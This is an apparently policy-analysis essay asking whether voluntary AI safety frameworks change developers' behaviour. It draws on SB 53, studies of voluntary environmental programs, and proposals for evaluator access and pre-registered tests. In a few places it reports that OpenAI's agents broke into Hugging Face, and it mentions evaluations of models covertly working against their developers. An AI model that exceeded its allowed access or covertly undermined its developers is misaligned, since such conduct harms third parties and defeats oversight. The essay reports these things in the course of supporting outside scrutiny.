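The developer builds the safeguard only if there is both a promise and a law, because skipping it costs more than $50 million only when both are in place. Adding a 10% chance of a $1 million fine would raise the expected cost by just $100,000.

In this example, the developer would not have built the safeguard if either the promise or the law had been absent, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it came from the promise. Researchers could establish that both were necessary, but they could not divide the credit between them even with perfect data.

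### Do developers promise less when promises are enforceable?

If breaking a promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less or to use vaguer words. SB 53 seems to encourage this because it enforces whatever a developer chooses to write, so the developer with the most demanding framework takes the greatest legal risk. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor. He described it as letting a company pick its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as the company follows the plan and is honest about it.

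The evidence that SB 53 has already led developers to weaken their voluntary commitments is weak. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, which could suggest a link. But Karnofsky had begun arguing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California enacted the law. By the time of the change, Anthropic also had a separate document for its legal duties, so it had less need to weaken the RSP for legal reasons. Zhu found many weakened commitments in revisions from 2024 and early 2025, before SB 53 could have caused them.

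OpenAI's conduct fits the theory somewhat better. In May 2026, three months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, it published its separate Frontier Governance Framework. Its reported reply to the Midas Project had disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but not whether the law made it binding. With a separate legal document, OpenAI might find it easier to argue that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary. But Anthropic had separated its documents before anyone accused it of breaking SB 53, and a company might separate them just to keep its paperwork in order.

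The law may even have made some commitments broader, since Anthropic's compliance framework, unlike version 3.0 of its RSP, could cover a large cyberattack.

Developers do not always resist enforceable rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed the year before (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Unlike a stricter framework of its own, a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors. An expert suggested to Fortune (2026) that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI also had an interest in looking responsible a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

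Keeping a promise out of the legal document may not protect a developer. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on 16 November 2026. The attorney general's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws are much older than SB 53, and a company can break them without having written a safety framework.

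The state has not yet proved these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But if a court accepts that broken safety promises can mislead the public, voluntary frameworks will carry more legal risk than the developers may have expected. Researchers would then find it even harder to treat the RSP as purely voluntary.

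### Laws modelled on frameworks

Frameworks also influenced the laws. GovAI describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a committee amendment required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols. The committee took its recommendations from a report by the state's working group on AI, but thresholds had been central to the RSP since 2023.

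Under SB 53, safeguards that some developers adopt voluntarily could also affect what the law requires of others. A large developer must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If most leading developers voluntarily adopt a new biology filter, the rest may have to explain how they have taken it into account.

How much of the law's effect can be credited to voluntary frameworks depends on what legislators would have done without them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first RSP, so the EU would almost certainly have regulated AI anyway. The requirement to write a safety framework came later, in the code of practice, and was probably influenced more by the companies' example. California's case is harder to judge because legislators could already draw on several companies' frameworks when they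 passed SB 53 in 2025.

The effect attributed to voluntary frameworks depends on the counterfactual. If OpenAI had abandoned its Preparedness Framework in 2026, California's SB 53 would still have required it to have a framework. The effect of OpenAI's own policy is therefore limited to whatever it contains beyond what OpenAI would have written to comply with the law. But if no developer had ever published a framework, California might not have required one. In that comparison, some of the safeguards that developers now build to comply with SB 53 count as an effect of the early frameworks.

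Frameworks may also have made the laws weaker. Because companies had already written their own rules, legislators could require them to publish and follow those rules. Such a law was probably easier to pass than one with fixed safety standards, but it let developers set the standards themselves.

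## What have causal studies of voluntary programs in other industries found?

Economists have studied voluntary programs in other industries since the 1990s, with much better data than anyone studying AI has had. They could compare hundreds or thousands of factories inside and outside a program, usually using pollution figures that factories had to report by law. Most of these studies found smaller effects than the programs' sponsors claimed, and several found no effect.

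### Seventeen toxic chemicals

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The program was called 33/50 because it aimed to reduce national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies agreed to take part. They did not have to set individual targets, and EPA did not penalize companies that refused or dropped out. It offered participants publicity, certificates and technical information. By EPA's count, the country reached the 50% goal a year early.

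Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared participants and non-participants in the chemical industry, correcting for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. It also raised companies' expected long-run profits but lowered their current return on investment, which suggests that participating required some sacrifice.

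Later work questioned this result. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, followed 19 industry groups to 1995 and concluded that releases fell because of an independent trend, not because of the program. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, explain that the earlier effect disappeared once Vidovic and Khanna controlled for companies' reductions before 1991 and the general year-to-year decline.

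Gamper-Rabindran's 2006 study left out the two of the 17 chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because an international treaty was already phasing them out. Bi and Khanna report that she found significant reductions in some industries but not others, and that the results also depended on whether the chemicals went into air, water or land.

### Credit for old reductions

EPA launched the program in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, so a company that joined in 1991 could get credit for cuts it had made in 1989. Suppose a company released 100 tons in 1988, 75 in 1991 and 60 in 1995. EPA would record a 40% reduction, although the company had cut 25 of those 40 tons before the program existed. It might also have cut the other 15 tons without the program.

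Bad publicity may have prompted companies to cut their toxic releases before anyone proposed a voluntary program. In 1989 the public began to see companies' figures in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), EPA's register of releases from factories.

GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by US congressional auditors, found that by 1992, releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals had fallen by 40%. But 40% of that reduction took place before the program began, and companies outside the program accounted for 26% of it. These two shares may overlap, so participants' cuts after the program began made up between 34% and 60% of the total reduction. That share is an upper limit on what the program directly caused among its participants, because some of them would have cut their releases anyway.

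Including the two chemicals covered by the treaty also made the program look more successful than it was. According to Bi and Khanna, these two made up about 14% of releases in 1988 and fell by 86%, while the other 15 fell by 40%. By my rough calculation from these figures, about a quarter of the total reduction came from the two chemicals, which companies had to phase out anyway.

Safety frameworks could receive credit in the same way for OpenAI's earlier tests of GPT-4.

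### Which plants took part?

EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants had joined. Bi and Khanna matched 1,268 participating companies to 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had made their own commitment. A study that treats all 5,832 plants as participants includes many that made no commitment of their own, which could hide a real effect.

Bi and Khanna therefore compared individual plants. Their draft found that participating plants cut their releases at an annual rate 35% higher than other plants did. If other plants cut their releases by 10% a year, for example, participants cut theirs by 13.5%. Plants that joined in the first year made the largest reductions, while later joiners did not do significantly better than plants that never joined. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also found a significant effect,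 but it was smaller when they used company-level data.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, also used plant data but found no significant effect after adjusting for differences between the plants. They compared the 126 plants that had made a commitment with 1,908 that had not, all owned by companies that had joined.

The unadjusted reductions between 1991 and 1995 show how much depends on which companies and plants researchers include.

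| Group | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in Vidovic and Khanna's sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Plants in Vidovic and Khanna's sample | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| All plants of participating companies in EPA's data | 52.3% | 39.5% |

The first row suggests that the program had no effect, while the second suggests that it had a considerable effect. Vidovic and Khanna's sample contains only publicly traded companies, which may have faced similar pressure whether or not they joined.

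The two plant studies also make different comparisons. If a company joined and then cleaned up all its plants, Vidovic and Khanna would find no difference between plants that had made a commitment and plants that had not, even if the program had caused the whole improvement. Bi and Khanna include plants whose owners never joined, so they could detect that effect, but differences between companies are more likely to bias their results. The evidence on 33/50 remains mixed. A modest effect is plausible, but it would be much smaller than the 50% reduction EPA reported.

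### Responsible Care

The chemical industry wrote its own program, Responsible Care, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's main US trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program covered more than 100 management practices, such as preparing for emergencies and reducing waste, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements.

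In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using TRI data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because releasing a pound of arsenic is much worse than releasing a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

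Companies that joined were larger and better known than those that did not. They were also dirtier than others in the same line of business, which is the opposite of the selection usually suspected in AI. Dirtier companies had more to gain from the program's reputation and any advice it offered.

After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 10.8 percentage points among non-members but by only 1.7 points among members, a difference-in-differences estimate of −9.1 points.

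King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the program did harm. When they compared each company only with itself over time, members' slower improvement relative to their line of business was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on the few companies that joined late or left early, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look worse. But King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped.

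They also suggest that Responsible Care may have led non-members to improve by drawing attention to them. If so, the program was more effective than it appeared. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

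Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. To account for selection, they used instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. The estimate is reliable only if those factors have no other effect on pollution, but it agrees with King and Lenox's finding that members did no better.

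The program seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of serious accidents, those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, by more than half. One possible reason is that a company suffers much of the harm from an explosion at its own plant, whereas its neighbors suffer most of the harm from pollution. A program that shares know-how can help companies do what they already want to do. By analogy, AI safety frameworks might more easily improve protection against the theft of model weights than against customers who want to make weapons.

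### Adding an outside auditor

In 2002 the chemical industry answered critics of its program by citing a new management system and a security program that outsiders would verify. From 2005 it required every member to be certified by an outside auditor. If the lack of checking had been the main problem, members' pollution should have started to fall faster than non-members' after these changes.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Pollution was falling at both certified and uncertified plants, and certification did not measurably change the difference between them. One explanation is that auditors certified how a company managed its environmental work, not how much it polluted, so a plant could have kept excellent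 records without reducing its emissions.

The results for ISO 14001 are more favorable. This international standard requires a company to have a system for managing its effects on the environment, and outside auditors certify that it does. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US plants regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified plants reduced their emissions faster than the others. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified plants also complied better with environmental law.

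ISO 14001 doesn't limit emissions either, so it is unclear why it would succeed where certification under Responsible Care failed. Plants that sought ISO certification may have been more determined to improve, and the statistical corrections may not have removed that difference. Responsible Care imposed auditors on companies that had joined under easier rules. Potoski and Prakash called ISO's enforcement weak because certified companies did not have to publish what their auditors found. Auditing may help, but these studies give no reason to expect an audit alone to make a developer safer.

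### Power companies and banks

Under Climate Challenge, which began in the 1990s, US electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and each utility chose what to promise. Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000), in *Voluntary Behavior by Electric Utilities*, found no evidence that joining led utilities to make larger cuts in their carbon dioxide emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, also found no overall difference in emissions reductions between members and non-members, but found that utilities that joined at the start reduced emissions more than those that joined later.

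Bi and Khanna found the same pattern in the 33/50 program. Companies that join early may be the ones that expect to do the work, while latecomers can benefit from the program's reputation without doing much. Early joiners might have done more even without a program, and the same may be true of the first AI developers to adopt frameworks.

Many banks have promised to align their lending with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions, usually by 2050. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses loan records from 19 European countries to compare banks that made such commitments with banks that did not. The committed banks reduced lending to the polluting sectors they had targeted, but so did the other banks. The committed banks' borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets of their own. The committed banks did receive better ratings for environmental and social responsibility.

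A bank could therefore have truthfully reported that it made a promise and then lent less to polluters. Only the comparison with other banks showed that the promise probably had no effect on its lending.

### What do the more successful programs have in common?

Darnall and Sides combined nine studies published between 1999 and 2007. Overall, participants improved no more than non-participants, and programs in which companies monitored themselves did particularly badly. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Darnall blamed weak goals and said specific, challenging goals lead to better performance. Some of the nine studies probably cover the same programs as the work described above, so the combined analysis is not fully independent evidence.

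The table compares the programs on three features that might explain the differences. It also includes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US power companies set up to improve safety after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

| Program | Outside checks | Penalty for failing | Measurable goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Mandatory public data | None | National, not for each company | Disputed |
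| Responsible Care to 2004 | Few | Expulsion, but none by 2000 | Chosen by each company | No fall in pollution; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Certification | Loss of certificate | Chosen by each company | No detectable change in pollution |
| ISO 14001 | Certification | Loss of certificate | Chosen by each company | Faster fall in emissions |
| Climate Challenge | Few | None | Chosen by each utility | No overall effect |
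| Banks' net-zero promises | Few | Little beyond bad publicity | Chosen by each bank | No difference in lending |
| INPO | Plant inspections | A regulator that could close plants | Safety standards | Judged successful, without a comparison group |

No feature separates the programs that succeeded from those that failed. Both groups include programs with outside checks. Having a measurable goal made 33/50 much easier to study, but did not settle whether it worked.

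The evidence is strongest for penalties, but it comes largely from one example. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with greatly reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. INPO twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A power company that ignored INPO therefore also risked government action. Rees wrote a detailed history but did not compare INPO's plants with similar plants outside it, and nuclear safety might have improved after Three Mile Island without INPO.

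The effect of a credible threat of regulation is hard to measure because the threat usually affects everyone. If all companies cut pollution to avoid a new law, comparing participants with non-participants will miss that effect. Through its Tox-Minus program, Ohio asked some of its largest polluters to cut emissions voluntarily. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016) found that participants reduced emissions covered by the Clean Air Act significantly more than non-participants did. This suggests that a voluntary program may work better alongside existing law, though the law could also have affected the two groups differently.

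Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, lists outside pressure or a threat of regulation, impartial evaluation, and a forum for revising the rules as features of effective programs. The list is sensible, but later results on Responsible Care show that a program can add an outside evaluator without a measurable fall in pollution. *Resources* (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, was more pessimistic. After reviewing several programs, it found voluntary measures hard to argue for when the aim is a major change in behavior.

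### Does any of this apply to AI?

The programs with the worst results resemble safety frameworks in some ways. Companies in Responsible Care and Climate Challenge chose their own targets, as AI developers choose their own thresholds, and outsiders had little power to enforce those targets. But these programs called for general improvement, such as "ongoing reduction of wastes", while some AI frameworks specify a particular response to a particular finding, as with Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4.

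King and Lenox also describe how a shared label can act as a smoke screen. Companies that carry it look equally responsible, so outsiders cannot tell which ones are doing the work. This danger may be smaller in AI, because each developer publishes its own framework and outsiders can at least compare the texts.

Researchers could not simply repeat these studies on AI developers, because there are too few developers. In King and Lenox's data, Responsible Care's estimated effect on relative improvement was only about 0.11 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much results normally vary). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison would need roughly 1,200 independent observations in each group. With only six developers in each group, the effect would have to be at least 14 times as large for the same chance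 of detection. A framework might have an effect that large on one practice, such as whether a developer has a biology filter, but probably not on a developer's safety work as a whole.

The outcome is also much harder to measure. The TRI gives pounds of each chemical for thousands of plants, and companies had to report to it whether or not they joined a program. Even so, GAO found it difficult to determine whether the reported reductions were valid and permanent. Reporting is likely to be more biased when companies choose what to disclose. Vidovic and Khanna cite a study that found companies selectively reported their greenhouse gas reductions to the US government. King and Lenox had studied one of the most measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, so they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

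Catastrophes are too rare to replace such data. If the chance of a major AI disaster were 2% a year without frameworks and 1% with them, the chance of a disaster-free decade would be about 82% without frameworks and 90% with them. Such a decade would therefore be weak evidence of whether frameworks had halved the risk. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could study chemical accidents because thousands of plants had enough of them to analyze.

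These studies are therefore better evidence about how people misjudge voluntary programs than about how well AI frameworks work. Participants' emissions often fell substantially, and companies could show they had kept their promises, but the comparison group had often improved just as much. A similar problem is likely to arise when someone credits a framework with a new safeguard. However, a null result for chemical plants does not show that Anthropic would have built its filters without the RSP.

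INPO may be the closest match to AI, because it covered few companies and tried to prevent rare disasters, but it had advantages that AI frameworks lack. Government regulation limited competition between power companies, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. INPO's inspectors visited members' plants and were backed by a regulator that could close them. The maximum fine for AI developers under SB 53 is far smaller than the cost of closing a nuclear plant.

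## Which records and observations could settle the question?

INPO's inspectors could enter a member's plant and see how its staff worked. People who study AI frameworks mostly have to rely on what developers choose to publish. But the best evidence of what a developer would have done without a framework is in its own files. Some of those files probably exist already, and a developer could create others before its next major model so that nobody has to reconstruct its intentions years later.

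### Inside the developer's files

| Record | If the framework mattered | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Launch reviews | Managers wanted to launch but changed the date or the safeguards to meet the framework | Managers had already settled both, and someone cited the framework afterwards |
| Minutes of boards and safety committees | Members argue about how to meet a requirement, or reject a launch plan | Members hear a summary and move on |
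| Release calendars, including old versions | Dates move after a test comes close to a threshold | Dates move just as often for models far below any threshold |
| Staffing and computing budgets | Spending rises for dangers the framework covers | Spending rises equally for dangers it leaves out |
| Requests for exemptions | Managers refuse some that would bring in money | Managers approve nearly all of them |
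| Reports of non-compliance | The company fixes the problem at some cost | The company closes the report or rewrites the rule |

Old drafts are more useful than final versions, because whoever writes the final version already knows what happened. Suppose a calendar gives a launch date of 3 June, a biology test returns a high score on 20 May, and the next day someone moves the launch to 24 June. That sequence is consistent with the framework having caused the delay. If someone had instead moved the launch on 12 May because the company was short of computing power, the test could not have caused the delay, whatever the company said later.

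Budget records can help show whether a framework changed spending only if they also include the company's spending on risks the framework doesn't cover. Suppose a developer spends $4 million a year on biology filters before it adopts a framework and $10 million after. If its spending on fraud filters, which the framework doesn't cover, also rose from $4 million to $10 million, the company was probably just growing. If fraud spending rose only to $5 million, the framework is a good candidate to explain up to $5 million of the biology budget.

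The number of exemption requests is easy to misread. A year with none could mean that staff took the rule so seriously that nobody bothered to ask, or that the rule didn't stop anyone from doing what they wanted to do. Researchers would need to read any requests and find out which customers or projects the company gave up because of the rule.

Board minutes may contain little evidence of the RSP's influence, even if it shaped a decision. Under the RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and then inform the board. The board has to approve the report itself only if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The internal feedback on a draft Risk Report, which the two executives receive before they approve it, is a better place to look for an objection that changed a plan.

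People also write differently when they expect outsiders to read their files. Once researchers announce that a memo citing the framework counts as evidence, companies have a reason to produce such memos. Records from 2024 and 2025 are therefore more trustworthy than records companies write from now on.

### How much access is enough?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors should see a developer's governance records and how it allocates computing power, and interview its staff. A study of frameworks would need nearly the same records.

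The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and are mostly limited to judging a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to affect their conclusions.

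AAL-1 is too low to settle whether frameworks matter. An auditor who tests a finished model can find out whether its biology filter works but not why the company built it. AAL-2 would probably be enough, provided it included old calendars and budgets, because a company would struggle to forge years of these records consistently.

Brundage and colleagues focus mainly on compliance, so an auditor would also have to ask what the company had planned before each rule applied. That would add little work once the auditor had the files.

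### What Anthropic's Risk Reports have revealed

The RSP requires each Risk Report to describe any missed Roadmap goals and noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report. Over several years, the reports should therefore provide a dated history of what Anthropic did.

In its second report, published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A company that only wanted to look good might have left this out, so the admission is some evidence that the reporting requirement works. But for those eleven months, outsiders were crediting the RSP with a safeguard that was partly missing. It would be useful to know whether Anthropic repaired the gap faster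 than similar faults in filters that the RSP doesn't cover.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, also found problems in the automated research section of the first report, from February. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey. METR was persuaded partly by evidence that emerged after the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

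*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact anything. METR had much more access when it studied how fast research at Anthropic was speeding up, but the public saw less of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

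Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speedup could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable for research methods, but it would be a much weaker reason to hide the date of a safety committee meeting.

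These reviews assessed how dangerous Anthropic's models were, not what the company would have done without the RSP. METR (2026) stated in its summary that its test of Claude Opus 5.5 that September was not intended to check compliance with a threshold. The RSP's yearly outside review covers only procedure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request a further outside review of a Risk Report, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report.

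### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could in principle read most of the records in the table.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping this promise. On 15 October 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about its practices.

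METR's team is not allowed to see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. If Anthropic's lawyers advised on whether a launch would break SB 53, that advice is probably privileged, and it might be the best evidence of whether the company acted because of the law or the RSP.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, for its evaluation, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture has so much business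 at stake with Anthropic that it is a poor choice to judge whether Anthropic's policy made any difference.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyze models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access and that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

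The fourth organization, Transluce, may come closest to studying whether frameworks matter. It will first examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two organizations also plan a follow-on study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. To detect an effect, Transluce would need to see decisions about models on both sides of a threshold, including plans that OpenAI abandoned.

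Under an unusual condition in its agreement, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The condition would seriously hinder a study of motives, since an employee's memory of a meeting may be the only evidence of what managers wanted.

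Employees may also be less willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, a lack of complaints from OpenAI employees is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

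The terms of such agreements can change quickly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic's position seemed to have softened three days later. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

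### Regulators, courts and whistleblowers

| Route | Produced by December 2026 | Available to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Reports in February and August | Redacted versions |
| Outside reviews of those reports | Several by METR, a pilot by SecureBio | The reviews, but not all their evidence |
| Embedded evaluators | METR at work in Anthropic; four agreements at OpenAI | The main terms; no findings known from the new arrangements |
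| EU AI Office | Developers' frameworks and model reports | Mainly what developers publish themselves |
| California under SB 53 | Confidential summaries and reports | Combined, anonymous figures, due from 2027 |
| Anthropic's internal reporting channel | Updates to its board | The policy, not the individual reports |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Emails and testimony | A good deal, much of it too old |
| Senate and FTC inquiries | Both opened | No internal launch records known |

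Officials in Brussels and California may already hold useful material, but outsiders cannot use most of it. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand more documents from developers since August 2026. It could ask for launch reviews, but its job is to enforce the law, so it has little need to know why a company complied.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would rather hide, but their reports are a biased sample because they leave out the cases where the rules worked. Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible RSP violations, whether or not the company has confirmed them. The company promises to tell the board promptly about a confirmed violation with serious safety implications, but says only that it "may" tell the public. Even a public yearly count of these cases, with the time taken to fix each problem, would help researchers.

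Courts can force companies to hand over documents. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accuses it of abandoning its original non-profit mission. Public records from the case include emails from the company's early years and testimony about the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework a month after that removal, so these records are better evidence of how the company made decisions before it had a framework than of what the framework changed.

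California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident is more promising, because OpenAI might have to produce records of who decided what in 2026 and why. But the case began only in November, and a settlement could keep the documents private.

The inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Senate could also reach internal files. Tom's Guide describes the FTC's inquiry as industry-wide, which would allow comparisons between companies. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Investigators trying to determine who was at fault for the breach will probably focus on July 2026 and may never ask for routine launch schedules.

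### Four tests to prepare in advance

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, warns that companies do not usually make claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify (Cotra 2026, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Claims about dates, budgets and plans are easier to check. Researchers and developers could agree now on what to record and which results would count for or against an effect. The cutoffs below are somewhat arbitrary, but choosing them in advance prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the results.

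| Test | Counts for an effect | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed plans | The company planned at least a quarter of its safeguards only for a model above the threshold, and builds them | It planned the same safeguards either way, and older files give other reasons for them |
| Release forecasts | Models that trigger safeguards launch at least two weeks later than expected, compared with other models | After enough launches to be sure, the difference is less than a week |
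| Staff interviews | Most engineers and product managers bring up the framework unprompted, and dated files support them | Few do, or the files contradict them |
| Dropped commitments | Practice gets worse where the company dropped a commitment but not where it kept one | Both change by about the same amount |

**Sealed plans.** Before testing a model against a threshold, a developer could list the safeguards it will use if the model is below the threshold and those it will use if the model is above it or too close to tell. It could publish a hash of the list, a short code that would change if anyone edited the text, and release the list itself after launch. Suppose the developer lists five safeguards for either result and three more only for a model above the threshold. If the model crosses the threshold and the developer builds all eight, the crossing explains at most three of them.

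The other five need more investigation. Anthropic prepared ASL-3 before it had finished testing Claude Opus 4, so its two lists might have been identical even if the RSP was the reason for both. Identical lists are therefore evidence against an effect only if older files show that the company wanted the safeguards regardless of the RSP. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for ASL-3, which included fake model weights as bait for thieves, is a partial precedent. But Anthropic called the plan non-binding and did not specify what it would leave out if a model was below the threshold.

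**Release forecasts.** Outsiders forecast when each major model will launch, before anyone announces whether it has triggered stricter safeguards. Launches often slip, so the delay has to be compared with that of other models:

effect = (average delay of models that trigger safeguards) − (average delay of models that do not).

Suppose models that trigger safeguards launch an average of 31 days later than forecast, and other models 10 days later. The estimated effect of the safeguards is then a 21-day delay. If individual delays typically vary by 20 days, comparing four models that triggered safeguards with six that didn't would give a margin of error of about 30 days, so the difference could be due to chance. With 12 and 18 models, the margin would be about 15 days, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

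Forecasters who expect a model to reach a threshold might include the resulting delay in their forecasts, which would hide it. They should therefore give two dates, one in case the model reaches the threshold and one in case it doesn't, and researchers should measure delays from the second. More capable models may also be late for other reasons, so internal calendars would still help. METR's study of Anthropic shows that developers can release some of this information. The study gave the months in which Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

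**Staff interviews.** Karnofsky's account of the RSP's influence is detailed, but it comes from one senior person who chose what to discuss. Researchers could ask staff in several departments the same questions in the same order, starting with "When did you last change a launch plan, and why?" and mentioning the framework only at the end. A sales manager's unprompted complaint that the framework lost the company a customer would be better evidence than a policy adviser's praise. The interviews should be private and include former employees, and the company should not choose who takes part.

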